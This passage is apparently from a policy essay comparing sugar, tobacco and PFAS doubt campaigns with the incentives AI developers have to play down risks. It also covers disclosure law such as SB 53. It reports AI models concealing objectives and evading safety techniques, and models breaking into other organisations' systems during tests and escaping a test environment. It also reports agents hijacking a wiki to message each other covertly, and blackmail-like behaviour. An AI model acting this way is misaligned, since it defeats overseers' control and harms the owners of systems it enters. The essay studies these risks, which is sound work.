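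*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces the industry's undisclosed funding of Stare back to 1944, which shows a much longer relationship than the review alone suggests. But at least one of the early projects was about tooth decay, so the money is weak evidence that the industry bought his opinion of fat.

It is harder to explain an unpublished experiment by the scientists' own views. From 1967 to 1971, the foundation paid for research at the University of Birmingham in England on rats with and without gut bacteria. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) report in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* that the results suggested gut bacteria help sugar raise blood fat levels. Sugar also seemed to be associated with higher levels of an enzyme that earlier research had linked to bladder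 cancer. The foundation ended the project and published nothing. The findings were preliminary, and sponsors drop projects for many reasons, but the sponsor made the decision in this case.

Intent is easier to establish from the tobacco files than from the sugar documents, because the same tobacco executives received the private warnings and approved the public denials. The sugar documents mostly record what a funder hoped other people would write.

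### Did doubt cause the delay?

A company can try hard to delay a rule without making any difference, because other things may delay it anyway. Smokers were addicted, asbestos and tobacco supported whole towns, and politicians from those towns had reason to resist regulation regardless of the scientific evidence. The US Navy was slow to protect its workers from asbestos even though it didn't sell any.

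Government agencies also failed to act on evidence they already had. In 1991 congressional auditors found that the EPA had evaluated industry test data on 13 chemicals and judged three of them harmful, but had regulated none of the three. GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* notes that two caused birth defects and that workers' exposure exceeded safe levels. One of the two, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* later attributed much of the EPA's reluctance to the law, which set standards for action so high that they usually discouraged the agency from trying. DuPont's silence about PFOA therefore can't be blamed for all of the delay in regulating it, since the EPA might have done little with the data.

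Scientists can delay regulation without industry's help. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* distinguishes opposition by vested interests from the resistance of scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. But the two are hard to separate, because a demanding standard of proof makes a small amount of doubt more useful to a company, and companies have lobbied for such standards.

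Two causes of delay can also overlap. Suppose a campaign of doubt would delay a rule by 20 years and a weak law would delay it by 15. If both delays start at once, the rule would come only 5 years sooner without the campaign. If the agency can't start building its legal case until the doubt clears, the delays add up to 35 years, and the rule would come 20 years sooner without the campaign.

Research on doubt campaigns mostly measures steps that come before legislation, such as what reviewers concluded about passive smoking or which articles opioid companies cited. Gaber and colleagues attribute a forty-year lead in knowledge to PFAS makers. That lead would equal the delay in regulation only if governments had been ready to act as soon as the companies knew.

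A convincing estimate of how long industry messaging delayed regulation would compare places or periods with similar evidence and laws but different amounts of messaging. Without such an estimate, it is reasonable to believe that doubt contributed to the delays over tobacco and climate change, where companies spent heavily for decades to promote it, but not to claim that it added a specific number of years.

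### When the warning is wrong

Some early warnings are mistaken, and a company that disputes one of those is right. The European Environment Agency's first collection of case histories, published in 2001, contained only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

For the second collection, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such examples. They listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each one against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't real.

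| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a feared return of a corn disease in 1971, the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, and American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. The swine flu programme vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them died from side effects.

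Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their count can't establish that, because the 88 cases are a sample of complaints about regulation, drawn largely from a few books by its critics. Nobody knows how many warnings there were in total. The count of four false alarms could also rise substantially if the unsettled cases prove harmless.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to how an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), classified risks. He argued that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real even where no one had demonstrated any harm. For instance, he said it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He wrote that even a nonexistent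 risk could be classified as real by those criteria.

The list offers Cox some support. Hansen and Tickner count the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. They may also err in the other direction, since they treat the health effects of Teflon as unsettled, while the C8 Science Panel found probable links between PFOA, long used in making Teflon, and several diseases. They concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by their finding that there were few false alarms.

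Alarms that never led to regulation also matter when judging companies. A coffee seller who disputed the link with pancreatic cancer, or a vaccine maker who disputed the link with autism, would have used some of the same arguments as a tobacco company. A saccharin maker who insisted in 1977 that bladder cancer in rats was weak evidence of a risk to people would have done the same. Scientists now generally agree with the saccharin maker's claim, but the labelling decision was still reasonable because nobody could have known then that the claim was right. Historians seldom include such companies when they study manufactured doubt, which makes disputing a warning look like stronger evidence of bad faith than it is.

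### Which conditions hold up

The conditions drawn from earlier cases are not equally well supported. This ranking puts first those that hold up in comparison with companies or periods in which the condition was absent.

| Rank | Condition | Best comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company can sell the product without giving a regulator its evidence | Ordinary chemicals with drugs and pesticides; heart trials before and after registration | Measures missing or selected evidence, not intent |
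| 2 | The harm is slow or hard to trace | The sudden and gradual harms of leaded petrol | Explains how long concealment lasts better than how often companies try it |
| 3 | The business depends on the hazard itself | Cigarettes and oil with CFCs and nuclear power | Only four industries, which differ in many other ways |
| 4 | Liability makes ignorance cheaper than testing | Few direct comparisons | Lawsuits also encourage care and expose secrets |
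| 5 | No competitor gains from stricter rules | DuPont and CFCs | Nuclear operators improved without such a competitor |
| 6 | Companies coordinate through a trade group | None that separates the cases | Honest and dishonest industries both did it |

Rules on evidence rank first because researchers could count the chemicals that lacked data and the trials with favourable results, rather than starting from known scandals. But the missing pesticide studies show that companies don't always submit evidence even when they are required to. Slow harm ranks above dependence on the hazard because leaded petrol caused both sudden deaths, which led to bans within months, and gradual poisoning, which continued for decades.

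To build a systematic sample, researchers could list every product that drew a credible warning in a given period, including those that later proved safe, rather than start from known scandals. They would record each company's circumstances on the date of the warning. Reviewers who didn't know how each case turned out would then judge whether the company had obscured its research. They would need internal files from all the companies, not just those that lost in court.

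Such a sample would have to be large. If 40% of companies with some condition obscured their research and 20% of those without it did, a study would need about 80 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Companies that act together also can't count as separate cases. The cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 made one joint decision, so they are closer to one case than to five.

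Getting the files would be the hardest part. One model is the EPA's audit programme for chemical companies, which the agency designed after hearing complaints that very high penalties discouraged companies from searching their old studies and reporting what they found (EPA 1991). An amnesty like this can bring out research that lawsuits would not have reached, but only from companies that choose to take part.

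## The harms, profits and rivalries of AI developers

In 2018 a scholar of catastrophic risk asked whether AI companies would one day spread doubt about the dangers of their technology, as tobacco companies had. The scholar was writing about superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which was then a distant prospect. The scholar argued that companies would have a motive once AI became very profitable and regulation threatened the profits. They would also have an unusually good opportunity, because many computer scientists already sincerely doubted the danger and nobody could settle the question by experiment.

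AI developers have a great deal of money at stake, though most of the profit has yet to appear. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A company whose investors are waiting for profits has at least as much reason to resist a costly rule as a profitable one.

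People can also still honestly doubt the risks of AI. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts disagreed about how likely severe harm from AI was, and even about whether anyone could build AI that matches people at almost every mental task. Progress since then has made it harder to doubt that such AI can be built, but it hasn't settled how likely severe harm is.

The uncertainty may grow as the models improve. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Tobacco researchers, by contrast, could expect each decade of data to reduce their uncertainty.

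The 2018 forecast included two more advantages that cigarette makers lacked. Many of the people best able to judge the risk work for the companies that create it, and some of those companies control how the public gets its information. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and some of them presumably ask it whether AI is dangerous. That gives Google an opportunity to mislead them, but it isn't evidence that Google has done so.

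The same forecast allowed that a company might instead talk about the danger to look responsible and so avoid regulation. In a survey of 45 projects to build general AI, only two dismissed the risks. So the conditions for a campaign of doubt are largely in place, but they don't show which kinds of harm a company could successfully play down.

### Sorting the harms

AI can do harm in many ways, and some are much easier to trace than others.

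| Harm | When people notice | Main difficulty in tracing it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack carried out with AI | Often within days | Attackers hide their tools | Plane crash |
| Chatbot user in a sudden crisis | Within hours or weeks | The person may have had other troubles | Plane crash |
| Chatbot user who slowly becomes isolated | Over years | Many other possible causes | Asbestos |
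| Job applicant who loses out to AI | Perhaps never | Nobody knows who would have been hired | Leaded petrol |
| Catastrophe without precedent | Possibly too late | No earlier cases to study | Neither |

Criminals have already used AI to find software weaknesses and write malicious code in high-profile attacks, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Victims often learn of such attacks quickly, but they may not know which AI model the attackers used.

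*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes security tests in which four of Anthropic's models got into real systems that belonged to other organizations. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic could reconstruct these steps because it was running the tests. The system's owner had only its own records, and might have seen just a stranger using a valid password.

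When a criminal uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer can keep similar records and so know more than the victim does, much as Boeing knew more about its software than the pilots did. If the criminal downloads the model and runs it privately, the developer has no such records.

Chatbots can harm people quickly or slowly. A conversation that precedes a suicide may survive on the person's phone, and parents who have sued chatbot companies have relied on such conversations. They still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, but they know which product to examine. It is harder to show that a chatbot caused someone to gradually stop seeing friends over three years, because loneliness has many causes and may have led the person to the chatbot in the first place. Researchers would need to follow large numbers of people for years to distinguish cause from effect, while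 the developer already has records of who talked to its product, for how long and about what. For this kind of harm, developers are in a position close to that of the asbestos companies.

Reduced hiring is even harder to trace to a particular victim. Suppose 5,000 beginners apply for jobs in some trade, and employers hire 900 of them instead of 1,000 because of AI. Then 4,100 people are turned away instead of 4,000, and none of them can show that they are among the extra 100. A weak economy could also have caused the drop in hiring.

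AI developers are badly placed to hide job losses. Governments count jobs themselves, whereas Johns-Manville controlled its workers' medical results. Developers know which tasks their customers hand over to AI and could withhold that information. But a company that advertises how much work its model can do will find it awkward to argue that the model doesn't replace workers.

### A disaster with no earlier cases

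Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash. An AI system that escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic might do so much damage the first time that nobody would be able to apply what they learned from it.

A record without catastrophes is also limited evidence of safety. Suppose developers have released 100 powerful models without a catastrophe. If each release carried a 3% risk, the chance of 100 safe releases in a row would be about 5% (0.97^100). A statistician using the usual 95% standard could therefore rule out a risk above 3% per release, but not a risk of 2%, which would be alarming. This calculation also assumes that the next model is as safe as the earlier ones, but developers build each new model to do things the earlier ones couldn't.

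Most of the evidence before such a disaster would have to come from tests and near misses. Developers hold much of that evidence but may not understand all of it. Anthropic warned investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model that misbehaved could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Such a fault could stay hidden for a long time, as asbestos fibres do, and the company would not know about it either.

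A company in that position can still mislead the public by sounding more certain than it is. Outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong before a disaster, so this is the easiest of the harms to play down until one happens. After a disaster, the concealment could end within days.

### Living from AI and living from advertisements

In the earlier industries, companies that depended on a hazard for their income held out longest. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly everything from AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Advertising supplied about 6% of that, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), and people see the advertisements because they use ChatGPT.

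Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn, mostly on computing. The table compares them with Alphabet, Google's parent. The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The others come from company filings, and Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reported Alphabet's.

| Company | Revenue at the current yearly rate | Spending commitments | Commitments in years of revenue |
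|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $750 billion | 15 |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $895 billion | 13 |
| Alphabet | $510 billion | $1,080 billion | 2 |

The three totals may not count the same things, and measuring commitments in years of current revenue can overstate the burden on a fast-growing company. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic can meet these commitments only if they keep growing, so a rule that held back their next model could hurt them badly. Some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments even if it loses customers, and Mills reported that the company could lose its access to computing if it missed certain payments.

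Customers disliked OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and by the end of November the company's revenue was about 20% below what it had expected, a gap of roughly $12 billion a year. The poor reception was only part of the cause, but the risk of losing revenue over a weak release gives OpenAI a strong reason to worry about a test result that would delay its next model.

Google, Microsoft and Meta could survive a strict rule more easily. Of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, $96.3 billion came from Google Services, mainly search and other advertising. In *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, 王 (2026) reported that Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after its capital spending that quarter. Meta mostly uses AI to make its advertising work better, so it has fewer sales of AI to lose. (xAI belongs to SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.)

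But these companies are spending so much on AI that their old businesses protect them less each year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta also spent more than it took in, but it still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

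Companies with other income can better afford either to be honest about AI or not to be. Other income made CFCs easier for DuPont to give up, but it can also pay for a long dispute. Meta absorbed $9.89 billion in litigation-related costs in a single quarter and still made an operating profit of about $13 billion.

### Can a developer sell AI without the hazard?

For some harms, AI developers are like the nuclear companies, which could make their product safer and keep selling it. For others, they are more like Exxon, which could not easily do the same.

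Developers can turn away many dangerous customers without losing most of their business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be about $1.7 to $2.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. This is a lot of money, but Anthropic's revenue grew by more than that in a single quarter, so the company could do without it. Developers can also change how a chatbot responds to a distressed user and keep the user.

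AI developers can't easily separate the risks of a model from the abilities they sell. A model that finds weaknesses in software so that its owner can repair them can also find them for a thief. Customers pay more for a model that works for hours without supervision, but such a model is also harder to stop when it goes wrong. In the case of lost hiring, the harm can be the product's purpose, since an employer may buy the model to hire fewer people.

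A developer that discovered a flaw in its safeguards could therefore admit it, fix it and continue developing its models. Admitting that the next, more capable model was too dangerous to build would be much harder, because the developer's spending plans depend on building that model. Developers are probably under the most pressure to play down evidence of this second kind.

### Do investors decide?

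Some critics argue that AI companies will always put profit first, whatever their founders intended. They say that only investors and big technology companies can pay for the computing, and that these funders will move their money to a competitor if a developer holds back. They conclude that a safety-minded company must chase profit or fall behind.

Anthropic has some protection against this. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Its seven founders kept control when it sold shares in November, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way. Founders with that much power can ignore shareholders who want them to play down a risk, but they can also ignore those who want them to disclose one. Their control also doesn't free the company from paying its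 computing suppliers.

Anthropic has at least once given up business to limit how others use its models. It refused to let the US government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. One refusal doesn't prove the critics wrong, especially since it may have pleased other customers, but the refusal is hard to explain if investors decide everything.

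Employees have some power as well. Anthropic warned investors that staff might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its safety values. Skilled researchers are scarce and competitors want them, so they can punish a dishonest employer by leaving, a power asbestos workers didn't have.

### Hostages who compete

Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic's business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Nuclear companies faced the same risk after Three Mile Island and responded by inspecting one another.

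AI developers have taken a smaller step. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that doesn't list xAI as a member. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about their models' weaknesses, threats to the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agreement has led to concrete improvements in safety and security but doesn't specify them. It describes nothing like the nuclear industry's inspections or private ranking of operators.

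The forum wants to keep this sharing separate from any duty to report incidents to a government. It argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation near misses rests on similar reasoning and has worked well, but NASA is a public agency. If only the companies see the near misses, a regulator has to trust them about how often and how badly their models fail. The forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, which would reduce this problem if the companies included embarrassing cases.

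The companies have often disagreed about regulation, and taking sides on a bill is ordinary lobbying rather than obfuscation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers included Google and Amazon, also opposed it. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. The governor vetoed the bill.

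As with the climate bill, a rule could hurt some competitors more than others. Suppose safety tests cost every developer $500 million a year. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's current revenue, but half the revenue of a developer with $1 billion in sales. A company in Anthropic's position would then have a reason to publicize evidence of danger, and perhaps to exaggerate it. It has another reason if customers prefer a careful supplier. The State of AI, a news site, notes that Anthropic's willingness to name the danger has been part of its brand. Cigarette makers had ruled out competing for customers in this way.

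One candid company matters more in AI than it did in energy. People learned nothing about Exxon's oil from Exelon's support for climate rules, but AI developers build their models in broadly similar ways. When Anthropic reports that its models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, people have good reason to ask OpenAI and Google about theirs. Those companies will find it harder to stay silent once the result is published and others can look for it in their models.

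### The models anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models. Bommasani and colleagues counted models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the notable frontier models of early 2025, and none of those companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon released an open model in December 2026.

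Open-weight models weaken the case for restraint by any one company or country. If a criminal can download a Chinese model that is good enough to help with an attack, a rule that makes American models refuse will prevent fewer attacks. The Chinese developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies or see what people do with them. An American company can make this argument honestly, and it can also use it to oppose a rule it dislikes for other reasons.

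The strength of the argument depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is several months, a rule on the closed models still gives defenders that time to prepare.

Open weights also help researchers, who can test the model without its maker's permission. Outsiders had no such access to DuPont's unpublished studies. Findings from open models may also apply to closed models of a similar design.

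### Would executives hide a danger to themselves?

The executives of AI companies differ from those of Johns-Manville in one obvious way. An AI catastrophe on the largest scale would kill them and their families too, so it seems strange that they would hide evidence of it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The executives believe that such a catastrophe could really happen.
2. They care more about preventing it than about what they would gain by hiding the evidence.
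3. Revealing the evidence would make the catastrophe less likely.
4. The harm in question would fall on them.

If all four are true, an executive who hides the evidence is acting against their own interests.

Some executives clearly believe in the danger. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. One of the company's researchers resigned in September 2026, saying that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the risk of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). But Zuckerberg was publicly sceptical of such dangers in the 2010s, and fear of extinction would not stop an executive who thinks the chance is close to zero from hiding a worrying test result. Money also affects these beliefs. Someone whose fortune depends on the next model has a reason to believe a low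 estimate of the risk, and experts disagree enough that one will always be available.

Amodei's estimate is also a reason to doubt how strongly fear guides behaviour. Someone who sees at least a 10% chance of disaster and builds the technology anyway has accepted a very large risk. The usual explanation is that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better if careful people do. This may be right, but it changes what an executive gains by speaking publicly about the risk.

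Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, would count it as a loss of 100, and would gain 2 by hiding a bad test result. If revealing the result would lead to rules for every serious developer in the world and cut the risk to 5%, revealing it is worth 5, so the executive should do it. If only the executive's own company would slow down, the risk might fall to 9.5%, and revealing the result would be worth 0.5, less than the gain from hiding it. Rules that bound American companies but not Chinese ones might cut the risk to 8.5%, which would make revealing the result worth 1.5, still less than the gain from hiding it.

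The executive may even think that speaking up is dangerous, because the risk might rise to 11% if a less careful competitor took the lead. Besides weakening the argument from shared danger, racing can therefore give an executive who sincerely fears the catastrophe another reason to hide the result, and to do so with a clear conscience. Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, described a milder version of this pressure. The State of AI reports Coxon's view that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

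The argument also doesn't cover harms that executives don't share. They are unlikely to lose an entry-level job to AI or to depend on a chatbot for company, and their businesses are better protected against hackers than a small hospital is. For these harms, they are much like the tobacco executives, although many tobacco executives smoked and so faced their product's risks themselves.

Shared danger therefore discourages executives from obscuring research on risks if they believe a catastrophe could happen and expect an honest report to bring rules that cover their competitors. It also gives these executives a reason to want such rules. Other executives face the ordinary pressures of the business, and the table shows whether each one encourages them to disclose or obscure the research.

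| Condition | Effect on the likelihood that developers obscure risk research | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large sums at stake | Raises | Most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have little other income |
| Honest doubt among experts | Raises | A company can quote sincere sceptics |
| Slow harm to chatbot users | Raises | Many other causes, and developers hold the records |
| Lost hiring | Unclear | Victims can't be identified, but governments count the jobs |
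| Cyberattacks | Unclear | The attack is often visible, but the model behind it may not be |
| Catastrophe without precedent | Raises | Nobody can point to an earlier case |
| Dependence on the hazard itself | Unclear | Developers can reduce misuse, but they sell the abilities that make it dangerous |
| Competitors who gain from candour or stricter rules | Lowers | One company's findings raise questions about similar models |
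| Joint action through an industry body | Unclear | Companies share faults with each other, but not necessarily with regulators |
| Open-weight models | Unclear | They weaken the case for restraint, but outsiders can test them |
| Staff who care about safety | Lowers | They can leave for a competitor |
| Danger to the executives themselves | Lowers for catastrophes, if they believe in them | Racing can cancel or reverse the effect |

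## Outside access to evidence about AI, and the law

Researchers can start testing a new AI model as soon as it goes on sale. But they can't test models the developer never releases, see results it doesn't publish, or read its records of how people use the product. So how easily a developer could obscure a risk depends on what evidence would reveal it.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

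A researcher who suspects that a model will help with a cyberattack can pay a modest fee to ask it for that help, thousands of times if necessary. If the developer has published the weights, the researcher can also study the model's inner workings and remove its safeguards to see what it does without them. Outside scientists had much more trouble getting the labelled PFOA they needed.

Rare failures are harder to find from outside a company than from inside. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with people in distress. A researcher who stages 10,000 such conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A developer whose product has 10 million of these conversations a month would have about 100 cases involving real people in its logs each month.

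| Evidence | What outsiders can do | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a released model | Test it, unless the developer closes their account | Machine tests of cigarettes |
| Inner workings of an open-weight model | Examine and alter them | None |
| Training data | Usually read only a general description | A secret tobacco blend |
| Usage logs | See them only through the developer, a leak or a court | Johns-Manville's medical records |
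| Unreleased models and unpublished tests | See them only if the developer or an employee shares them | DuPont's toxicity studies |

Evaluation groups such as METR examine some internal evidence, but on terms the developer has agreed to. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor" that would legally protect outside evaluators who test models in good faith.

Some failures leave evidence on computers the developer doesn't control. In 2026, researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken over a disused German-language wiki. The agents had used it for two months to send one another messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

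Outsiders can therefore learn what a released model can do more easily than they could learn what PFAS could do, but they have more difficulty than tobacco researchers did learning how the product affects people over time. Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer by asking people about their habits and checking who fell ill, and cigarette makers had no better records of who smoked what. A chatbot company, however, can keep a dated transcript of every conversation. Developers' advantage over outsiders is largest for models used only inside the company, since outsiders may not know those models exist.

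### Who pays for the research

Researchers who can get evidence may still depend on the industry for money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared how the tobacco industry and 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, funded universities. They collected the sponsor lists of academic conferences and looked up the past and present employers of workshop organizers.

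NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least two of these companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organizer with a current or recent tie to one of the companies. The exception, a workshop on AI in finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks. A conference on technology's effects on society, now called FAccT, took money from Google in all three of the years checked.

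Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, because they can't prove it. But they point out that Google has itself argued that funding distorts research. It dismissed a critical group's work on the grounds that Oracle, a Google opponent, had funded the group.

Sponsor lists can't show whether funding changed researchers' conclusions. Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking was more informative because it compared reviews by authors with and without industry ties. A similar study of AI would test whether researchers with ties to developers report less risk than others do. The result is hard to predict because developers' own staff have published some of the most worrying results.

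The conference figures also predate the chatbot boom, so they are weak evidence of how dependent the field is today. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies still have far larger research budgets than universities, and journals have lenient rules on disclosing industry money. Readers of a reassuring paper may therefore not know which of its authors have worked for the company it concerns.

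### Falling scores for transparency

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on how much they publish about their models, using 100 indicators on topics such as training data, risks and use. The average score was 41 out of 100 in December 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

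The fall in the mean score overstates how much more secretive companies became. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and they averaged 21.5. Without them the mean would have been about 49. The researchers also made some of the indicators harder to satisfy, but that can't easily explain the largest drops, because most of the companies scored in both years lost fewer than 10 points or gained some. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points.

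Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of companies the researchers contacted that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was one of those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers compiled its report from public information.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14 and published nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but scored 32 and 26, so publishing weights didn't guarantee openness about anything else. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because corporate customers insist on knowing what they are buying.

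The index measures how much a company publishes, not whether the information is true. A company can score badly without obscuring any research, or publish a great deal and still leave out its worst result.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports and other public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk, and found that 32 companies acknowledged none. Most of these companies don't build general-purpose AI, so there is little reason for suspicion if, for example, a mining company's annual report doesn't discuss rogue AI.

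Of the 13 companies that build AI, 11 acknowledged that it can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which AI acts against the goals of its designers or users. None of the 100 companies mentioned developers racing one another at the expense of safety, which experts had rated among the most severe risks.

The omissions don't show that anyone hid a finding. Lawyers write annual reports largely to warn investors about what could cost them money, and discrimination lawsuits are a familiar expense. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not sold shares to the public. When Anthropic did so in November 2026, its prospectus discussed misalignment at length. It had a strong reason to, because securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about its risks.

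### Published plans and truthful statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

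SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. This comes close to banning developers from obscuring risk research, whether or not they do it to delay regulation. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

However, the ban applies only to catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A developer that hid evidence of its chatbot slowly isolating teenagers would not violate this part of the law, though it might violate consumer protection law.

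The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic currently takes in every eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably cost a developer more.

Under SB 53, developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. They must summarize the assessments they have made, but they largely decide which tests to run, so the law makes it harder to hide a completed assessment than to avoid making one.

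Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then check whether something redacted as a trade secret was actually an unfavorable test result.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach on the grounds that researchers haven't agreed on how to define or measure dangerous behaviour, and that fixed technical rules would leave less room to experiment. This is a good argument against writing one particular test into law, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how thoroughly to look for dangerous behaviour.

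### Reporting what went wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses the case to show how much incident reporting still depends on the developer's goodwill.

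The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But its definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as medical software. It covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights, so a break-in that damages no physical property may not count.

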